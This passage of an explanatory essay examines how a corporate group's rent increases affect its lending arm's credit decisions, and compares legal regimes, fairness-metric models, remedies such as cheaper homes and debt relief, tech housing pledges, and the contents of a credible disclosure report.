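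Oakland had offered to support its case with statistical studies. According to Courthouse News, the court replied that the studies showed only that discriminatory terms make foreclosure more likely, not that such loans "automatically" lower property values and then tax revenue. Hardly any study of a housing market could show that these effects are automatic.

This matters for the assessor's estimate that the rent increases left 200 renters unable to repay. If the increases were unlawful, a tenant might recover the extra rent, because that loss is the first step. Her refused loan comes several steps later, after a missed card payment and a lower credit score, so a court might call it too remote even if it accepted the estimate. Courts have practical reasons to stop early. The banks in the Miami case warned that restaurants and plumbers might otherwise sue over customers who had lost their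 homes and moved away. But ruling a loss too remote does not mean the lender didn't cause it, so the assessor has no reason to stop at the first step.

### A bank's record across an area

Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, federal regulators examine how well a bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighborhoods, and consider its record when it applies to merge or open a branch. Examiners can therefore find that a bank rarely lends in some parts of a city even though it treats its applicants evenly.

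The examination covers what a bank provides to an area but does not subtract what a related company takes out. A bank could therefore get credit for financing affordable apartments while its sister company raised rents a few streets away.

The Act covers a lender's role in a community more broadly than the other laws do, but it probably would not apply to the town's lender. It applies to banks with federal deposit insurance, and US law generally bars companies that own banks from ordinary commercial businesses such as running apartment buildings. A lender whose parent is a landlord is therefore more likely to be a finance company, which the Act does not cover.

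### State law and unfair business practices

States can enforce broader rules. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest, a company that uses algorithms to decide who gets a student loan and at what price. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on these allegations. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to set up a system of oversight for its models and report regularly to the state.

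One of the model's inputs was the average default rate among people who had borrowed to attend the applicant's college. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms than white applicants, and Earnest agreed to stop using it. Using this variable holds a student responsible for conditions at her college, which at a chain like Corinthian, which had raised its prices to create a need for loans, would have included the college's own misconduct. But the state did not claim that Earnest had helped raise default rates at the colleges, and its case did not depend on who had.

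Orrick's *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M* (2025) explains that the state relied on its Consumer Protection Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices. That law covers renting out property as well as lending, so an attorney general could in principle use it against a landlord's rents and its lender's loans in the same case. Federal agencies used similar bans against Corinthian and Uber, so those cases could cover false promises about jobs and earnings as well as the loans.

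These laws cover more of the firm's wider conduct than credit discrimination law does, but they apply only to conduct that is unfair or deceptive. A landlord that honestly announces a steep rent increase and follows the lease may not have acted unfairly or deceptively. The laws also mostly apply after harm has occurred. The Earnest settlement creates a continuing duty to check for harm, but that duty concerns the company's models.

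New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Lenders have challenged it in federal court, saying it pushes them toward decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the rule stands, lenders there will have to keep checking for unequal effects that federal credit rules now let them ignore. Like the old federal test, though, the rule does not cover a parent company's rents when they are merely the reason applicants have less money.

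### Impact assessments under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The main duties for these systems were to start on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment also clarifies who the exemption covers.

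Developers will have to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's rights. This check could catch false reports of late payment, but not an accurate record of a payment a tenant missed because her rent went up.

Article 27 also requires lenders to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a credit system. The lender must write down how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the lender will do if the harm occurs, and then notify a regulator of the results.

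In the town, a careful assessment would list the renters as an affected group and include the 100 who will probably borrow and default. None of the three fairness metrics requires this. The lender must also update the assessment when the facts in it change, so a large rent increase could require the lender to reassess the risk to renters.

However, the article is about harm from the use of the system. The lender could write that "rising housing costs" had made renters more likely to default, and would not have to add that its parent company had raised the rents. A regulator reading the document would learn that the renters were vulnerable but might blame a general market trend.

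### Due diligence by the largest companies

Another EU law, the corporate sustainability due diligence directive, focuses on the company instead of the algorithm. It requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their global "chain of activities", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it. Nobody has to prove discrimination for this duty to apply. A large enough parent company might have to examine the rents it charges as part of its own operations and its lender's loans as part of a subsidiary's.

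The directive will cover few companies. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that since amendments in March 2026, it covers EU companies only if they have 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, with some exceptions for franchising and licensing groups. Non-EU companies need €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The Tech Giant in Mandy's city would probably be covered if it were in Europe, but a landlord operating in one town would not. Accountancy Europe (2026) reports that the rules apply from July 26, 2029, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and that the amendments greatly narrowed companies' liability for damages.

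It is also unclear whether a lawful rent increase would count as harm to a human right. The directive's list of specific abuses mentions housing mainly in connection with employees' accommodation and unlawful eviction. Tenants would have to rely on a more general clause that refers to international human rights treaties, which include a right to adequate housing. A tenant who loses her home has a stronger argument than one who keeps it by spending her savings.

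The directive exempts banks from examining what their business customers do with borrowed money. The original version required the European Commission to report on whether financial companies needed additional duties, but the amendments dropped that requirement.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

The directive builds on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not binding, but they apply to companies of every size and give the clearest account of how a bank's duties depend on its part in a harm.

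A bank causes harm when its own activities are enough to produce it, for example if it discriminates against borrowers or seizes homes illegally. It should stop and provide a remedy.

A bank contributes to harm when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. For example, it might lend to a landlord on terms the landlord can meet only by forcing out poorer tenants. The bank should stop contributing to the harm and help provide a remedy. It should also use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the landlord's behavior, to reduce any remaining harm.

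If the bank makes an ordinary loan for an apartment building and the landlord then evicts people illegally without the bank's encouragement, the bank is linked to the harm only through its customer. Under the Principles, the bank should still use its leverage, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It need not pay for a remedy, although it may choose to.

The difference between contributing to harm and being linked to it can therefore be worth a lot of money to a bank. In 2017 the Thun Group, made up of large banks, argued that banks would not normally cause or contribute to harm from their clients' operations. The UN human rights office disagreed. It said a bank could contribute by financing a client's harmful project. A bank at first only linked to a harm could also become a contributor, it said, if it knew about the problem and kept failing to take reasonable steps.

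In the town, the parent company causes the harm if its rents violate the tenants' right to housing. The lender is at least linked to that harm through its parent. If the lender's loans help tenants pay one rent increase and so make the next one easier to impose, the lender arguably contributes to the harm. The Principles apply regardless of how a company is structured, so putting the apartments and the loans in separate subsidiaries should not reduce what the group has to do.

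Under the Principles, companies should assess their actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what they find and check whether those actions worked. This is close to what the town needs, but the Principles give no method for estimating one firm's share of a disadvantage. Like the directive, they also have difficulty with tenants who became poorer but kept their homes.

### What no law compels

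The table compares the laws and standards as of December 2026.

| Law or standard | Does it cover the loan decision? | Does it cover the firm's wider conduct? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, for intentional discrimination | No | US lenders |
| Fair Housing Act | Yes, for housing loans | Rents, if they are discriminatory | US landlords and housing lenders |
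| Community Reinvestment Act | Only as part of a bank's overall record | Investment and services in the area, but not rents | US banks with deposit insurance |
| Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act | Yes, if unfair or deceptive | Yes, if unfair or deceptive | Businesses operating in the state |
| EU AI Act | Yes, including harm from using the system | Only as background to that harm | Lenders using high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 |
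| EU due diligence directive | Possibly, as part of the group's operations | Yes, if it harms human rights | The largest companies, from July 26, 2029 |
| UN Guiding Principles | Yes, if it harms human rights | Yes, if it harms human rights | Nobody by law, though they address all companies |

None of these would require the town's lender to estimate how much its own corporate group had reduced applicants' ability to repay, and to report that estimate alongside its loan decisions. Such an assessment would cover any conduct by any company in the group that affects applicants' finances, whether or not the conduct was illegal or fell on a protected group. The lender would report how many renters the rent increases had left unable to repay, how many fewer renters it had approved as a result, and the projected effect on later rounds of loans.

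A very large European group might eventually produce most of the information needed to show how its rents affect its lending. Its lender would describe the risk to renters under the AI Act, and its parent company might examine the rents under the due diligence directive. But different departments could write the two documents without reading each other's work, and neither law requires anyone to calculate how the rents changed the loan figures.

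A lender in the United States could do the assessment voluntarily, but it would take a legal risk, because tenants who sued the parent company could ask for the results and use them as evidence. Regulation B keeps some voluntary self-tests confidential, but only if the lender designed the test to check its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and corrects the problems it finds. A study of the parent company's rents would probably not qualify.

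## Choosing a remedy and judging whether it works

A firm that wants to repair some of the harm can start with its loans. The lender can approve more renters, or make its loans cheaper, and less damaging to borrowers who fall behind. The parent company can lower its rents, offset them by funding cheaper homes, or compensate tenants for what they have already lost.

### Why a different threshold is not enough

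*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) compares changing a lender's threshold with changing what happens after a late payment. Its model resembles that of Liu and colleagues but tracks each person's chance of repaying instead of a credit score.

In each round, the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying, π, is at or above a threshold. A borrower's chance in the next round is then

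π + k if she pays on time

π − ck if she pays late

Here k is the benefit of paying on time, and c is how many times larger the damage from a late payment is. The chance cannot go below 0 or above 100%, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. Since a borrower pays on time with probability π, her chance changes on average by

k × [π − c(1 − π)]

This is positive only if π is above c ÷ (1 + c). If c is 2, the break-even point is two-thirds. If k is also 5 percentage points, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying moves to 85% or 70%, for an average of 82%. A borrower with a 60% chance moves to 65% or 50%, for an average of 59%.

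Zhang and Hosoi's main result covers two groups, where the better-off group has at least as large a share of its members above every level of π. It assumes that the lender uses the same threshold for both groups and that nobody's π reaches 0 or 100% in the next round. Under those conditions, they conclude that no threshold narrows the gap between the groups' average π, and that the gap will usually widen. This is because more of the better-off group is above the threshold, and people above it tend to gain more from a loan.

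The paper's result needs another condition. It holds when the threshold is at or above the break-even point, but the proof overlooks thresholds so low that some loans do harm on average. Suppose c is 2, every homeowner has a 60% chance of repaying, every renter has a 40% chance, and the threshold is 50%. The lender approves only homeowners, their average chance of repaying falls to 59%, and the gap between the groups narrows from 20 points to 19. Setting the threshold below the break-even point still doesn't help renters, because the extra loans lower the average in whichever group receives them.

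Separate thresholds for each group don't solve the problem either. Zhang and Hosoi prove that a single threshold gives both groups their best possible average in the next round. A lender that departs from it can narrow the gap only by holding back the better-off group. Over many rounds, if nothing else changes people's chances, each group splits into people who are certain to repay and people stuck below the threshold.

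### Making a late payment less costly

Zhang and Hosoi therefore let a policymaker lower c as well. They simulated 20 rounds of lending under three policies:

- The policymaker changes only the thresholds.
- The policymaker lowers c for everyone and then picks the best thresholds.
- The policymaker lowers c only for the worse-off group, by twice the percentage, because the same resources cover half as many people.

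The researchers scored each policy on how equal the two groups ended up and how much the groups' averages improved, varying the weight on each measure. When equality counted most, changing only the thresholds often came out best, because it could close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. When overall improvement counted most, the simulations more often favored lowering c for the worse-off group alone, because that group had more room to improve. Putting less weight on equality could therefore lead to more targeted help.

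The best remedy also depended on each group's initial chances of repaying. If both groups began with low chances, only a large cut in c made much difference, and it worked best when aimed at the worse-off group. If both began with high and similar chances, a large cut for everyone was better. The scores are harder to trust because the formula, as printed, counts any change in a group's average as an improvement, even a fall. This may be a misprint, but if the simulations used it, their scores were too favorable to policies that hold people back.

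The researchers then tried the model on mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. Public application records don't show who later paid late, so they estimated the risk from 8,867 Fannie Mae loans made in the state in early 2017. They used four traits that appeared in both datasets: loan size, loan size relative to the home's value, the borrower's debts relative to income, and the number of units in the property. They applied the estimates to 2021 applicants and found that white applicants had the better distribution at every level of risk.

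When c was below 1, both groups eventually became almost certain to repay, so the choice of policy hardly mattered. When c was above 1 and the policymaker could cut it a lot, cutting it for everyone was best. If the policymaker had fewer resources, changing thresholds was best for equality, and lowering c for Black applicants alone was best for overall improvement. When c was 2, even with the best threshold, the average chance of repaying after 25 rounds was about 94% for white applicants and about 90% for Black applicants.

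These figures illustrate the model more than they measure the market in Massachusetts. In a simple regression, the four traits explained only about 2% of the variation in late payments, and adding credit scores raised that to 7%. The application records lack credit scores, so the researchers could not use the scores.

A lender controls part of c. It sets its late fees, decides how soon to send a debt to collectors, and may choose whether to report a first late payment to credit agencies. Zhang and Hosoi suggest reducing the effect of one late payment on a credit score and letting borrowers pause payments in a crisis. They cite evidence that pauses during the COVID-19 pandemic helped families keep some savings and pay other urgent debts.

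They also think the model may suit renters better than mortgage borrowers, because one missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing than one missed mortgage payment is to lead to foreclosure. In the invented town, one company controls the penalties for both missed loan payments and late rent. If a tenant pays the lender first and is then late with her rent, the parent company decides whether to start an eviction.

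In later simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues, unlike in this model, being refused a loan can harm the applicant. This strengthens the case for approving borderline applicants. But both studies test only changes to how the lender decides, not policies that make defaults less damaging.

### Comparing remedies in the town

In the town's figures, a default counts for 150 points and a repayment for 75, so c is 2. The table keeps the homeowners' loans the same, with an average gain of 42 points, and changes one thing at a time for the renters.

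| Remedy | Renters who borrow and repay | Renters who borrow and default | Points lost per default | Change per renter | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 150 | +15 | 27 |
| Approve 680 renters | 500 | 180 | 150 | +10.5 | 31.5 |
| Cut renters' interest rate to 19% | 440 | 60 | 150 | +24 | 18 |
| Halve the damage from a default | 400 | 100 | 75 | +22.5 | 19.5 |
| Pay for cheaper homes | 448 | 88 | 150 | +20.4 | 21.6 |
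| Remove the effect of the rents | 560 | 60 | 150 | +33 | 9 |

If the lender approves 680 renters, for example, the change per renter is (500 × 75 − 180 × 150) ÷ 1,000, or 10.5.

That row assumes, in the lender's favor, that the lender finds all 100 reliable renters it now refuses, who together gain 7,500 points. But to match the 680 approvals for homeowners, the lender must also approve 80 more renters who will default, and who together lose 12,000 points. The extra approvals would help renters overall only if each defaulter lost less than about 94 points, which means a c below 1.25. Removing the effect of the rents is better than this remedy however many points a defaulter loses, because it produces more good loans and fewer bad ones.

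The interest rate row uses the earlier assumption that 40 of the 100 defaulters would repay if charged 19% instead of 31%, so the lower rate would cost the lender nothing. If none of the 40 repaid, the lender would lose $24,000.

Halving the damage from a default might make some borrowers less careful about repaying. Renters would still be better off than now unless more than 50 of the 400 who repay stopped. In the table, this change applies only to renters. If it also applied to homeowners, they would gain 45 points and the gap would widen by 22.5.

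In the table's hypothetical case for cheaper homes, the parent company pays for enough of them to let 60 of the 200 affected renters repay a loan again. The number of homes matters less here than how many of the 200 renters they help.

The last row returns to the figures from the town where the company did not raise rents. It assumes the lender also refits its model, because a model trained on loans from the years of high rents would keep refusing renters who had become good risks. Even with a refitted model, the gap widens by 9 points, because renters were already less likely than homeowners to repay before the rent increases.

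Reversing the rent increases is the most effective remedy, but also the most expensive for the firm. If all 1,000 renters pay the parent company an extra $150 a month, reversing the increases would cost it $1.8 million a year. The lender earns only about $25,000 a year from its loans to renters. A firm in this position therefore has a strong financial reason to offer to change its loans rather than its rents.

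Compensation repays tenants for the extra rent they paid before rents came down. A tenant who paid $150 extra a month for a year has lost $1,800, and getting it back would let her clear a debt or rebuild her savings. But if her rent stays high, she will again have only $100 to spare each month. Compensation also doesn't remove a missed card payment from her credit record. The lender could at least stop counting missed payments from that period against her, as long as her rent has fallen.

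The assessor should write down what she expects before the firm acts. If the estimate of 200 renters is right, lowering rents should raise the share of renters who can repay from 50% to about 70%. If the share rises only to 55%, either the high rents did less damage than she thought or some of the damage remained after rents fell. If the firm can't change every lease at once, it could choose at random which buildings get lower rents first. She could then compare missed payments among tenants in the early and late buildings.

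### What technology companies promised and built

The best-known examples of offsetting are five large technology companies that have paid for housing near their offices. Meta made its pledge in 2019 amid criticism that well-paid technology workers had driven up prices and displaced residents, according to *Meta's Billion-Dollar Housing Pledge Stalls After Early Momentum* (2025). The table gives the latest figures available, mostly from the companies themselves or press reports in 2025.

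| Company | Promised | Spent or committed | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion in the first three years | More than 21,000 funded |
| Apple | $2.5 billion | More than $1.6 billion | More than 10,000 built or preserved |
| Google | $1 billion, including $750 million in land | $133 million of a $250 million fund after four years | 12,900 approved on its land, none begun |
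| Meta | $1 billion | A fraction of the pledge | 2,019 funded by late 2022 |
| Microsoft | $750 million | $750 million | More than 16,500 created or preserved |

Amazon and Microsoft supplied their own figures, and Microsoft describes its money as contributing to the homes. 9to5Mac reports Apple's spending and CRE Daily reports the number of homes, both drawing on the Wall Street Journal. *Big Tech's Billion-Dollar Housing Promises Still Largely Unfulfilled* (2025) reports that Meta cut its housing team in 2023 and that Google was considering selling a major site in Mountain View. Google's *4 years in* gives the spending from its fund, which had supported about 3,800 homes, just over 100 of them in operation.

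These totals measure different things. Approved homes may never be built, and "preserved" homes already existed. For example, Amazon's fund made a low-interest loan to a developer buying the 1,000-unit Barcroft Apartments in Arlington, Virginia, according to CoStar. Such a loan can protect tenants from a buyer who would raise their rents, but it adds no homes to the area.

The sums are hard to compare too, because much of the money is not a gift. Microsoft's *One Year Later* explains that $250 million of its pledge was a line of credit to a state housing finance agency. If a company lends $100 million at 2% when it could have earned 6% elsewhere, and is fully repaid, it gives up $4 million a year rather than $100 million, though the loan may still make a project possible.

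Companies also blame slow building on things they cannot control. Microsoft's *Closing Washington's Housing Gap* puts the average permitting delay in the state at 6.5 months and argues that money alone cannot overcome the rules that restrict supply. This is a fair explanation for a company that has to build homes to offset its effect on the market, but the town's parent company can charge less rent when each lease comes up for renewal.

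None of these totals measures how much of the harm the homes offset. In 2019 the advocacy group Working Partnerships USA estimated that Google's planned expansion in San José could cost renters an extra $235 million a year in rent unless the company helped add more than 17,000 homes (Fortune, 2019). If that was right, Google's entire $250 million fund was worth little more than one year of the harm in one city. The estimate was a forecast by a critic of the company, so it would need checking, but a company should publish this kind of comparison with its pledge.

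### Paying applicants until they qualify

A remedy can also give applicants money so that they meet the lender's existing standard. In *Beyond Fairness*, Lohia and colleagues (2022) estimate the cost of making such payments to Black mortgage applicants in the United States as reparations for housing discrimination.

They trained a model on applications from 2020 to predict who would get a prime loan. For each Black applicant predicted not to get one, they calculated the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, such as a larger down payment or smaller monthly debts. For instance, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home might qualify for a loan of $80,000, so an extra $5,000 toward the down payment would be enough.

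The model refused 41,830 Black applicants for conventional mortgages, and help with down payments or monthly debts could reverse 39,028 of those decisions. Down payment help would total $891 million, an average of $41,256 per recipient, and debt help would total $3.6 million a month, an average of $205. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that about 21,600 people needed down payment help and 17,600 needed debt help.

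Mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration require only a small down payment, so more down payment assistance made no difference. Of the 52,973 Black applicants the model rejected for these loans, 45,055 could qualify with help averaging $578 a month toward their debts.

So and colleagues also tested a real program. Evanston, Illinois, offered $25,000 for housing to Black residents who had lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors had. In the surrounding county, that sum would have reversed 27% of refusals for conventional mortgages if applicants put it toward a down payment, and 67% of refusals for federally insured mortgages if they used it to pay down their debts over two years.

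This approach avoids the main problem with lowering the threshold, because it improves the applicant's finances before she borrows. But the data contained no credit scores, and the estimate leaves out people who never applied. The estimate also covers only whether applicants get a mortgage, not whether they keep up the payments in later years.

Reversing a refusal can cost far less than the harm that led to it. The tenant whose rent rose by $150 has $100 to spare each month and needs $109 for the loan. An extra $9 a month would make the loan affordable, but she has lost nearly 17 times that much. A firm that paid only enough to make its applicants qualify would improve its approval figures and still keep most of the extra rent. The cost of reversing refusals is useful for planning a loan program, but it doesn't measure what a firm owes.

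### When a fairness score becomes publicity

Both the housing pledges and the loan metric are easy to advertise. CRE Daily notes that the 2019 pledges attracted much attention, while the shortfalls became clear only years later. The town's lender could announce today that it treats renters and homeowners equally, without mentioning that the claim covers only people who can still afford a loan at current rents.

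A score can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied software that predicts which new college students won't finish, so that advisers can offer them help. Colleges often buy this software from vendors and can adjust its results but not the model itself. The researchers built a stand-in for such a model using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario, then tried six methods of making its results fairer without changing the model.

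The methods moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. One method predicted success for 48% to 50% of each main age group. But it correctly identified only 58% of the students aged 25 to 35 who succeeded, down from 98%. It also flagged about half of all students for help, although advisers had time for a quarter at most.

Two other methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. In the comparison between international and domestic students, they therefore favored international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often. A favorable prediction can hurt a student who needs help. Under one of these methods, the share of struggling international students who the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56% to 77%.

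McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for cases where an institution's metrics converge while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. Their study simulated the vendor's restrictions at a single college, and missing out on advice is different from being unable to get a loan. But it uses real records to test Zhang and Hosoi's theoretical doubt about fixing only the decisions. The town's lender is restricted like the college, because it can adjust approvals but not rents. However, the lender's own parent company sets the rents, so the corporate group has chosen to keep them out of the lender's control.

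Choosing which of the firm's businesses to assess can decide the result before anyone collects data, so the firm should not have the final say.

More indicators can help, depending on who chooses them. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people fund small loans around the world. Nine employees from five departments joined workshops on how to judge the software that recommends loans to those funders. The resulting indicators cover outcomes, the consistency of the process, and how Kiva treats and represents people. The researchers plan to use them in a dashboard to prompt staff discussion about how to set up the system.

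A lender could apply that idea by tracking whether refused applicants get a useful explanation and whether borrowers in trouble can reach someone with the power to help. But Kiva's software recommends loans and does not decide who can repay, and borrowers did not take part in the workshops. In the town, the lender's employees might easily choose indicators that omit the rents, which tenants would be much less likely to forget.

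All of these measures need data on what happened afterward. A lender that knows only whom it approved can calculate demographic parity, but it cannot tell whether the loans helped. Similarly, a company that counts only the homes it funded cannot tell how many tenants those homes kept in the area.

### What a credible report discloses

A credible report on a lender like the one in the town would include:

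- **All the metrics:** the results for demographic parity, equality of opportunity and predictive parity, including any the lender fails, and who chose the one it advertises.
- **The numbers of people:** how many in each group applied, got a loan, repaid and defaulted each year, and how the lender estimated repayment among those it refused.
- **The boundary:** which companies and conduct the assessment covers, what it leaves out, and who decided.
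- **The harm:** how many people the firm's wider conduct left unable to repay, with a range and the alternative conduct assumed.
- **The cost of falling behind:** late fees, reports to credit agencies, debt collection and evictions by any company in the group.
- **The remedy:** money promised, given and lent, and how many of the people harmed it reached.
- **The test of success:** the result the firm expected, the result that would count as failure, and what happened to borrowers and refused applicants afterward.
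- **Independence:** who carried out the assessment, who paid for it, and what information the firm withheld.
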